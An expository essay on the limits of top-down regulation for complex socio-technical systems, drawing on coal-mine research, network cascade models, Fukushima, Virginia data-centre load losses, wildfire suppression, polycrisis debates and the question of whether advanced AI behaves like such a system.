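# Governing complex socio-technical systems and the limits of top-down regulation

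## What is a complex socio-technical system, and what is top-down regulation?

A socio-technical system is made up of people, organisations and technology, and its results depend on how these work together. A power grid, for example, includes generators and cables, but also control-room staff, companies that trade electricity, households that use it, and laws about who may connect to what. Financial markets, air traffic and industrial fisheries are also socio-technical systems, and some researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments often try to keep such systems safe through top-down (or command-and-control) regulation, in which a central authority sets the rules, monitors whether people follow them and penalises those who do not.

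Top-down regulation fits awkwardly with complex socio-technical systems because harm often comes from the way a system's parts interact, while a central rule usually applies to one kind of part at a time, such as a chimney, a bank or a product. Scholars of organisations, ecology, economics and law have argued for decades about how much this matters and what to do about it. They use the word "governance" for all the ways in which states, firms, courts, professions and communities steer behaviour, of which regulation by statute is only one.

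### The coal mines behind the term

The word "socio-technical" comes from research in British coal mines. In the late 1940s coal was the country's chief source of power, but the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity failed to keep pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a fellow in training there, had been a miner. Their 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, examined why better machines had not brought better results.

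Before mechanisation, small groups of miners managed the entire cycle of getting coal themselves. The new "longwall" method opened one long coal face and needed many more men, working over several shifts. Engineers designed the jobs around the equipment, so each man now had a single task, and supervisors took over from the miners the job of coordinating them. Trist describes that supervision as coercive. The machinery worked as intended, but introducing it broke up the groups that had made the old method succeed.

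Bamforth had also found a counter-example. In a new seam at his old colliery in South Yorkshire, miners had revived the self-managing group, although the work was now more mechanised. They swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Absence was low and productivity high. So managers had a choice about how to organise mechanised work, and those who assumed the machines dictated it had overlooked that choice. Trist concluded that people and equipment form one system, whose performance depends on how well they match. By his account, the term goes back to a paper he wrote in 1950.

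*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, gives a detailed account of a later comparison in the same research programme, which produced firmer numbers. The researchers studied two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay sheet. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as one team, shared one pay sheet equally, and decided among themselves how to rotate tasks and shifts.

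| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The gap arose partly from how each group was paid. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they cared little about coal they left for the next men to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and took little care in setting roof supports that another group would later have to move. Extra work took up 32 per cent of the time, and the researchers attributed 25 of those percentage points to work that one group had made for another. Officials tried to coordinate the groups with a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face, and first-line supervisors spent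 their days bargaining over it. Higher managers had lived with the loss for so long that they no longer noticed it and thought the conventional face perfectly normal.

The comparison covers only one pair of coal faces, and Trist and colleagues claim only to have established the direction of the effect. They expect the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. The composite team had chosen its own members, so some of the difference may reflect who joined. The mechanism is harder to dispute, since a separate payment rule for each task gave nobody a reason to look after what happened between tasks.

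Trist later applied the idea at three levels: the work group, the whole organisation, and the industries and institutions of a society. Grids, markets and most regulation belong to the third level.

### Complex and complicated

The usual starting point for defining a complex system is *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). Herbert Simon, an American scholar of administration, gave a rough definition rather than a formal one. A complex system has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. Simon allowed that the parts may explain the whole in principle, but he was describing what people can work out in practice. A system can be large without being complex in this sense, which is the one that matters for governance. *Lessons from complexity theory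 for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) still uses Simon's wording.

A jet engine is complicated. It has thousands of parts and few people understand all of them, but its designers decided how the parts would fit together, and engineers can run it on a test stand to learn beforehand how it will perform. An air-traffic system is complex because many of its parts, which include pilots, controllers, airlines and weather, respond to one another and to the authorities' rules. A storm over one hub delays aircraft, crews reach their legal limit of hours, and passengers in a city with clear skies have no plane. If an airport raises its landing fees at peak hours, airlines change their timetables, and then their competitors do too. There is no equivalent of a test stand for learning these effects beforehand. The distinction is one of degree, since an engine that flies through volcanic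 ash can behave in ways its makers didn't expect, but studying each part separately and adding up the results begins to fail as systems become complex.

Complex systems can still have an orderly structure, and Simon explained why many do with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the unit in his hands. Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Then Tempus completes 44 watches in every million attempts, since 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times is about 0.000044, while Hora completes nine units in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about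 4,000 times as long per watch. (A stricter calculation gives about half that, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Simon used the story to explain evolution, but it is also useful to regulators. If the units of a system affect one another only weakly, problems tend to stay within a unit, and an authority can reasonably write rules for one unit at a time. Problems may spread, and separate rules may fail, when the units depend heavily on one another. The units also do not always match the divisions on a map or an organisation chart. Simon proposed identifying social units by who interacts with whom, regardless of distance, and noted that telephone wires already allowed strong interactions between people far apart. He added that formal lines of authority in an organisation exist "only on paper", and that many other relations do as much to shape what happens.

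### Five terms, with a power grid for illustration

A system shows *emergence* when it has a property or pattern that none of its parts has alone. For example, generators hundreds of kilometres apart can start to swing against each other, sending slow surges of power back and forth along the lines between them, even though each generator would pass its own tests.

*Feedback* occurs when the effect of a change returns to act on its cause. If demand rises and the generators slow, a device at the power station called a governor lets in more steam, and the generators recover some of their speed. This feedback damps the disturbance, but other kinds of feedback amplify it.

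A *threshold* is a point past which a gradual change has an abrupt effect. For example, the load on a transmission line can rise gradually all afternoon with no visible effect, until the current exceeds the setting of a protective switch and the switch disconnects the line.

*Tight coupling* is a link between parts that lets a failure spread before anyone can step in. When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts to the remaining lines almost at once. This happens by physical law, without instructions from a controller, and leaves no time to consult a colleague. A waterworks with a full reservoir is more loosely coupled because its engineers may have hours to repair a pump before anyone loses water.

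A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each one causes the next. Cascades can cross from one network to another. In an example from Kolt and colleagues, a power outage brings down internet connections, and the loss of those connections causes further power outages, which can then affect telecommunications. This is also an example of amplifying feedback. Cascades are the main reason people who study such systems speak of *systemic risk*, the risk that a whole system fails and not just a part of it.

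### The three parts of a top-down rule

Top-down regulation consists of a standard, monitoring and a sanction. For a cement works, the standard might be that the exhaust gas may contain no more than 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. The company monitors the dust with an instrument in the chimney and sends the readings to an environmental agency, whose inspectors occasionally check that the instrument is accurate. The sanction is a fine, and also the loss of its permit if the company keeps breaking the limit. Each part depends on the other two. For example, the agency needs the readings to know whom to fine, and they are of little use if it cannot fine anyone.

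Regulators can write the standard to limit the concentration of dust in the town's air, to limit the amount that leaves the chimney, or to prescribe the filter. A tax on each tonne of dust instead lets the company decide how much to emit and pay for, although the tax collector still needs the instrument and the inspector. A fixed limit is attractive because everyone knows what the law requires and a government can be seen to act.

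An agency that writes such a limit relies on four conditions:

- It knows the hazard. Doctors had linked fine dust to lung disease before anyone drafted the rule.
- It can measure a quantity that tracks the harm. Milligrams per cubic metre will do, provided that less dust in the gas really does mean less disease.
- It can identify who is responsible. A chimney has an owner with an address. The exhaust of millions of cars, or the run-off from tens of thousands of farms, is much harder to pin on anyone in particular.
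- The activity changes more slowly than the rules. If the limit takes four years to negotiate, the works must still be making cement in roughly the same way at the end of them.

The conventional coal face roughly met all four conditions. Management knew what it wanted, could measure yards and tons, knew which group had produced them, and oversaw a method of working that hardly changed from month to month. The coal face still lost about a fifth of its potential output. Management measured each task separately, but most of the problems arose between tasks, so the second condition only appeared to be met.

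### Wicked problems

An emission limit also presupposes that people agree on what the problem is, and better measurement would not produce that agreement. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that there is no such agreement on many problems of public policy. They called these problems "wicked", meaning vicious or tricky rather than morally wrong, and contrasted them with "tame" ones.

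A tame problem can be extremely hard, but it is clearly stated and the person solving it can tell when it is solved. Rittel and Webber's examples include solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound and finding checkmate in five moves. Several of the ten properties they listed for wicked problems describe the lack of these two features. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it already points to a kind of solution. Someone who blames street crime on a shortage of police will look for a different remedy from someone who blames it on a shortage of opportunity. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. Planners cannot practise on a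 wicked problem because each attempt has lasting effects. For example, a city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood cannot put the neighbourhood back.

Removing dust from chimney smoke is a tame problem, and engineers have solved it. Deciding how much industry a valley should have, who should live downwind of it and what they should receive in return is a wicked problem that better filters will not settle. Complexity makes it hard to predict what a measure will do, whereas wickedness means that people would disagree about whether the measure had worked even after seeing its effects. Rittel and Webber distinguished rather sharply between wicked and tame problems, but most real cases seem to lie somewhere in between. Most people want to avoid blackouts, for example, but they may disagree about how much to pay to do so.

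### The main alternatives

Several other arrangements address one or more of these difficulties, and most keep some standards, monitoring and sanctions. Polycentric governance divides authority among many centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. In adaptive management, an agency treats its policy as an experiment, measures the effects and revises the policy according to a plan made in advance. Experimentalist governance sets goals centrally and lets local bodies choose how to meet them, but requires those bodies to report and compare their results before the centre revises the goals. In responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates to heavier sanctions when persuasion fails. Management-based regulation requires firms to analyse their own risks and write plans to control them, which a regulator reviews. In industries that learn from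 accidents, investigators establish why a failure happened and share the findings with everyone who might repeat it.

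## Why do interacting risks escape rules written for one hazard at a time?

Regulators usually divide hazards into categories before writing rules. One agency sets standards for power stations and another for telephone networks, and each may treat floods, earthquakes and equipment failures separately. This is reasonable when the parts of a system are loosely connected, as in Simon's story of the watchmakers. It works badly when failures pass back and forth between networks, when one event defeats several safeguards or falls outside every agency's remit, or when preventing small failures makes a large one more likely.

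### Failures that pass between networks

Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need the stations' electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) analysed how such mutual dependence affects two networks that would each be robust alone. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2010.

Each network in the model consists of nodes joined at random, with an average of k links per node. A node works only while it belongs to the network's main connected cluster, since a power station cut off from the rest of the grid is of little use. An accident removes nodes at random, leaving a fraction p. Some of the remaining nodes lose their connection to the main cluster and stop working too. P is the share of the original nodes that still work at the end.

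In a single network, a working node must meet two requirements. It must have survived the accident, which has probability p, and it must have at least one link to a node in the main cluster. On average it has kP such links, and in a random network the chance of having none is e^(−kP). So:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

When P is very small, the right-hand side is roughly pkP, so a main cluster can exist only if pk is greater than 1. With four links per node, p must exceed a quarter. The network therefore keeps a main cluster until it has lost about 75 per cent of its nodes, and that cluster shrinks gradually as losses approach that level.

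Now suppose that every node in one network depends on a partner in the other, and the partner depends on it. Both must belong to the main cluster of their own network. The two networks have independent wiring, so the second requirement applies twice and the probabilities multiply:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

When P is small, the right-hand side is now roughly pk²P², which shrinks faster than P does. A small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the pair has either a large working cluster or none. To find the point of collapse, write x for kP and rearrange the equation as pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))². The right-hand side is never less than 2.4554, a value it reaches when x is 1.2564. With four links per node, p must therefore be at least 0.61. The pair collapses when the accident removes about 39 per cent of the nodes, and immediately before that point 31 per cent of them are still working. Solving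 both equations for four links per node gives these values:

| Nodes the accident removes | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

Linked power and computer networks collapse in stages. When the first power stations fail, the computers they supply fail too. Losing those computers isolates others, and the power stations that rely on the isolated computers then fail. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, close to the point of collapse, the damage grew very slowly for many stages before the whole system broke down. An operator who watched only the middle stages might have thought the failures were ending.

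Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a design that protects a single network can weaken a pair of networks that depend on each other. A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes, called hubs, have very many links, because a random failure rarely hits a hub. In a dependent pair, a hub may rely on a partner with only one or two links, and it fails when that partner does. For the same average number of links, a pair of networks with hubs therefore collapses after fewer failures than a pair without them. An authority that tested each network separately would prefer the more dangerous design.

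The figure of 39 per cent is not an estimate for any real grid. The model ignores distance, so nodes fail at random and have partners anywhere, whereas a storm takes out neighbours together. It also leaves out repairs, and it omits overloads because it records whether nodes are connected but not how much electricity flows through them. Its assumption that every node needs a partner matters a good deal. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a later version in which some nodes can work without a partner, as a server with an emergency generator can. The collapse is still abrupt when 80 per cent of nodes need their partners, but gradual when only 10 per cent do.

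Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's national blackout of September 2003 to the coupling between the power grid and its communication network. They illustrate this with a simulation in which one failed power station brings down more than half the system. The simulation assumes that each server draws power from the nearest station. The real blackout began with the loss of transmission lines carrying imports from Switzerland, so the Italian case illustrates the model but does little to confirm it. Their general result, that isolated networks collapse gradually and dependent ones abruptly, has stronger support. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, draws the same contrast.

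### One wave, several safeguards

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station off from the grid. The reactors that were running shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, so the cooling pumps needed electricity, and emergency diesel generators started up to supply it. Less than an hour later the tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded most of the generators and much of the switchgear. The fuel in three reactors melted. One generator that did not need seawater for cooling kept running, which was enough to save reactors 5 and 6.

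The plant had a grid connection and backup generators. This design looks very safe if the two fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a long grid outage and the same chance of losing all the generators. The chance of both in one year is then one in a million. But if one earthquake can bring down the power lines and also cause the wave that floods the generators, the chance of losing both may be close to one in a thousand. Separate rules for earthquakes, floods and power supply can each be sound and still not cover an earthquake that causes both a flood and a loss of power.

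Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own commission to investigate the direct and indirect causes of the Fukushima nuclear accident and the emergency response, as described in *The official report of the Fukushima nuclear accident independent investigation commission*. The commission found that the regulator and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Regulators had also told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, because it was so unlikely. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. beSpacific's *Report*, an entry on a research blog, reproduces the commission's main conclusion that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, with root causes in the organisational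 and regulatory system and not in the competence of any individual.

This makes Fukushima a less clear example of complexity defeating regulation than people often suppose. The hazard did cross categories, but the people responsible had noticed it and had several years to move or seal the generators. Better rules would have achieved little under a regulator unwilling to use them. In 2012, Japan replaced the agency with one outside the ministry. *Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares four investigations of the disaster, found that the reforms appeared to follow the investigations' main recommendations but questioned whether officials had really begun to put the public's interests before those of the utilities.

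### The data centres that left the grid

In northern Virginia, grid regulators had no authority over the equipment that caused a sudden loss of electricity demand in 2024. The region has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. At about seven in the evening on 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line there, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated and explained what happened in its *Incident Review* of January 2025.

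Most faults on power lines last only a moment, so automatic switches disconnect a faulty line and then reconnect it to test whether the fault has gone. The switches on this line tried to reconnect it three times at each end. The fault was permanent, and local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, although no dip lasted more than 66 milliseconds. The protective equipment cleared every fault correctly.

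Data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also had a control that counted dips and, after three within a minute, typically moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. Nobody lost power, but with so much less demand, frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment to bring the voltage back to normal.

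NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counting rule, both of which worked as designed. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand. NERC's standards applied only to companies on its register, which did not include data centres. Its review left open whether large users should be registered and what would count as large.

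The same thing happened again in February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, puts that loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. A third event, on 22 July 2026, was much larger. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives a timeline from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A cable pulled free of its sleeve, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their own generators. This raised the voltage on the grid, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of those preliminary figures. It restored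 the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, against a limit of 30.

In the network models, a server with its own generator makes collapse less likely because it depends less on the grid. In Virginia, backup power kept the data centres running, as their owners wanted, but the simultaneous switch to it disturbed the grid, and in 2026 the first group's disconnection triggered the second's.

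Binding rules have been slow. On 16 July 2026, six days before the third event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centres and similar users by the end of the year. As of August, according to PJM, that first set would not specify how large a disturbance a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. Wharton reports that it would cover conditions for connecting to the grid and the data that grid planners need for their models, with the requirement to stay connected expected in 2027. That would be about three years after the first event. PJM had already faced a similar problem with wind and solar equipment that disconnected during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary guidelines for that equipment in 2019.

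The draft also shows how hard it is to write a rule for single sites when the hazard comes from many sites acting together. Many small sites with the same setting can do as much damage as one very large site, but the draft would apply only to sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres dropped off the grid in July 2024, which works out at an average of 25 megawatts each. The rule may reach more of them than that average suggests, because some centres may be larger than the amount they shed and the draft allows several buildings to count as one site.

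A central rule could probably deal with this hazard, because engineers can measure whether a data centre stays connected during a dip, and every data centre has an owner. But the industry grew faster than the rules, and the largest loss more than doubled while the authorities were still deciding whom their standards should cover.

### Fire suppression and stored-up trouble

A rule can also meet its target for decades and make the system more dangerous as a result. In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe argued that this happens often in the management of forests, rivers and fisheries. They observed that command and control assumes a problem with clear boundaries, a simple structure and effects roughly in proportion to their causes, but managers apply it to natural systems that have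 none of these features. The control reduces the system's natural variation, which makes the system less resilient, meaning less able to absorb a shock and recover. Holling and Meffe therefore expected outside shocks to do more damage after a period of successful control than before it.

Forest fires in the American West are one example. Many of the region's pine forests used to burn every decade or two. These fires stayed close to the ground, killing seedlings and burning dead wood but leaving the large trees standing. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted the aim of controlling every fire by ten o'clock the morning after its discovery. Crews became very good at it. Seedlings that fire would once have killed grew into dense thickets, and dead wood piled up beneath them. When a fire did escape, it could climb through the thickets into the treetops and kill the whole stand.

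If a hillside gains one unit of fuel each year and burns every ten years, each fire consumes ten units. If crews put out nine fires in every ten, the hillside burns once a century on average, and that fire has a hundred units to consume. Fuel builds up more slowly in practice because dead wood rots, but fires are most likely to escape crews in the worst conditions, when the weather is hot, dry and windy. Meanwhile, the fire agency's record shows a 90 per cent success rate, and people who trust that record build houses among the trees. The share of fires that crews put out is easy to measure, but it becomes a less reliable measure of the danger over time.

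The argument that suppression leads to large fires is strongest for dry forests that used to burn often. Some high-altitude forests, including much of Yellowstone, burned rarely but severely long before there were fire crews, and decades of suppression changed them less. A warmer, drier climate has also made fires larger.

Holling and Meffe's idea also depends on something accumulating each time the authorities prevent a small failure. In a forest, fuel that does not burn this year is still there next year. But putting out a kitchen fire does not leave the building with more fuel than before, so there is no reason to let small kitchen fires burn. The idea is therefore most useful for asking what builds up while a particular rule is working. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, tried to make the theory easier to apply by separating its elements and setting out the causal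 paths between them.

Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should preserve the important kinds and ranges of natural variation. For a forest, that means letting some fires burn and lighting others in mild weather. They also claimed that more command and control could not be the solution, but that seems too strong. A central fire agency can plan and carry out controlled burns itself, provided it stops judging its success by how few fires occur.

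### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Some researchers think that these mechanisms now operate together on a global scale. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) point to three long-term trends. The human economy has grown very large relative to the natural systems it draws on, connections between societies have become denser and faster, and technologies and institutions around the world have become more alike, so more of them share the same weaknesses. The researchers accept that dense connections can also help, since an undamaged region can send supplies to a damaged one, but worry that a global crisis may leave no region undamaged.

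In one account, a crisis involves three processes. Stress builds up slowly, as fuel does in a forest, until a system gives way. Several stresses act on one system at once. A failure then spreads through tightly coupled networks. How the stresses combine determines how to prevent the crisis. If each is necessary, as an outbreak of malaria requires both the parasite and the mosquito, removing any one is enough. If any one could overload the system alone, a regulator has to deal with them all.

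Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is 2008, when the financial system and the oil market both broke down. Oil rose from 90 dollars a barrel in January to nearly 150 by midyear, then fell below 50 by the end of the year. They suggest that the two crises interacted in the distant suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many households had weak finances and long drives to work. When petrol passed four dollars a gallon in June, more of these households could no longer afford their homes. Mortgage defaults rose, and securities backed by those mortgages lost value. The financial crash then reduced demand for oil, which brought the price down.

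The paper presents this trigger as a possibility and notes that researchers do not agree on one. The timing counts against it as the main cause. Mortgage losses were already spreading in 2007, and the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, three months before petrol reached four dollars a gallon. Expensive petrol may have worsened a crisis that had already begun. The paper's second example, the rise in food prices, rests on better-established links. Expensive oil raised the cost of farming, rich countries' support for biofuels diverted crops from food, and several exporting countries then banned sales abroad. Each country meant its ban to protect its own consumers, but together the bans pushed the world price higher.

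Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Crises can become entangled in three ways: a common stress may weaken several systems, one crisis may set off another, or two may keep making each other worse. Each calls for a different response. Cutting the link between two systems could stop one crisis from setting off another, but would not help if the same drought were weakening both.

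Critics doubt that the word "polycrisis" describes anything new. Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times*, which defends the term, quotes the historian Niall Ferguson's remark that it is "just history happening". e-mc2.gr's *What is this era of calamity we're in?* reports the political scientist Daniel Drezner's more specific objection that people who use the word assume crises strongly reinforce one another, though those feedbacks may not exist. In *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, however, Drezner has some sympathy for the concept and thinks its supporters are trying to say more than Ferguson allows. Lawrence and colleagues agree with the critics that the word is of little use if it merely means that several bad things are happening at once.

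Everything then depends on whether someone can demonstrate the causal links in a particular case. In Virginia, engineers could follow the failure from one device to the next, with a time for each step. No such record exists for the links between a pandemic, a war and a rise in food prices, so researchers have to infer them from events that happened only once. It is easier to count how often shocks coincide. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) examined how often different kinds of shock struck a country together between 1970 and 2019, and found that this levelled off or declined in every region after 2000. Shocks that coincide need not have caused one another, so the study cannot show whether crises cause one another. Its data end before the Covid-19 pandemic, but they count against the claim that crises within individual countries were becoming steadily more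 synchronised up to then.

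## Does advanced AI behave like such a system?

Most advanced AI systems run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People use them to answer questions and write software, and also as "agents" when other programs let them take actions. A single model resembles a jet engine in that its developer can test it before release. But Kolt and colleagues classify AI as a complex system. They argue that models gain abilities nobody predicted, that their output ends up in the training data for later models, that a flaw in one model can harm many products, and that AI is becoming entangled with infrastructure. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of them apply to only part of the AI industry's work.

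### Abilities nobody predicted

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The average error in those predictions falls fairly predictably as developers add weights, data and computation. Kolt and colleagues accept this but point out that the average error does not show which tasks a model will be able to perform. In 2020, for instance, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's request, which smaller models of similar design could not do.

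Another of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models, although the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Epoch launched a harder set of 50 problems in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had reduced the set to 43 problems and, as it explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42 per cent of the harder set had been impossible to answer in 2025, a perfect model would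 have scored 58 per cent, so most of the rise must be real.

A rapid improvement may still be predictable. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it produces the whole number in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts, and at 95 per cent in 60 per cent of attempts. Its score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though it improves steadily at single digits. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that researchers had reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a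 near miss.

Later research has partly restored the case that AI abilities can be hard to predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their average prediction error fell below a certain value. This held even when the scoring gave credit for near misses. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option, and those probabilities do not follow the overall trend.

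The all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for a regulator. A cyberattack with ten steps fails if any step fails, so steady gains at each step can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one quite suddenly. A developer that measures success at each step has a better chance of predicting this. AI's unpredictability therefore depends partly on what developers choose to measure, although they can only measure dangers that somebody has thought of.

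### Feedback through training data

AI models produce a growing share of the text on the internet, and developers use internet text to train new models. Kolt and colleagues worry that errors and biases could grow with each generation of models. The people developers pay to label training data also use AI models for some of that work.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the danger in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) by training each model on the output of the one before it. Unusual material disappeared first, and then the quality of the text declined. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models avoided this decline when researchers added the new output to the original human text instead of replacing that text. The internet is more like the second case, because old text mostly stays online. Kolt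 and colleagues also acknowledge that developers relied on model-written data to build some of the best reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1. AI output does affect later models, but whether it makes them worse depends largely on which data developers keep.

Developers have less control over feedback that passes through the outside world. When software predicts house prices, buyers and sellers may use the prediction as a guide. The sale price then moves towards the prediction and becomes data for the next one. Developers cannot filter this effect out of the data, because the house did sell for that price.

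### One defect in many products

Training a leading model is expensive, but adapting one is cheap, so many different products may rely on the same model and share its flaws. Some of these flaws are hard to contain. Kolt and colleagues cite models that produced insecure code and also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. An attack that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other models with a similar design.

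Kolt and colleagues complain that the definition of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act largely ignores such cascades. This seems a little harsh, since the definition requires that the harm "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which covers a defect that spreads from a model to the products that use it. That condition fits less well when models from separate companies fail in the same way.

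Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, they compared pairs of models, drawn from 71, on the multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, out of 14,042. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, the pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share mistakes.

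Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and human candidates share mistakes too. The answer key may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it examined on a similar test chose the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on each of six more. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

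More recent models share even more of their errors, according to Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, a task that developers often give to AI when training other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides roughly as much independent evidence as this number of judges:

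n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation among these three was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The table compares them with panels that include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
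| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel provided more independent evidence but made slightly worse decisions, because its weaker members were wrong so often. A more diverse panel is therefore not always better. The correlation of 0.56 is also uncertain, because judges who are right 92 per cent of the time make only about 32 errors in 400 comparisons, so a few mislabelled examples can change the result considerably. If 4 per cent of the reference answers were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, the measured correlation would still be about 0.48. On another set of 300 comparisons, where the same models were right only 71 per cent of the time, the correlation was 0.60. Mislabelling alone would explain that figure only if about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

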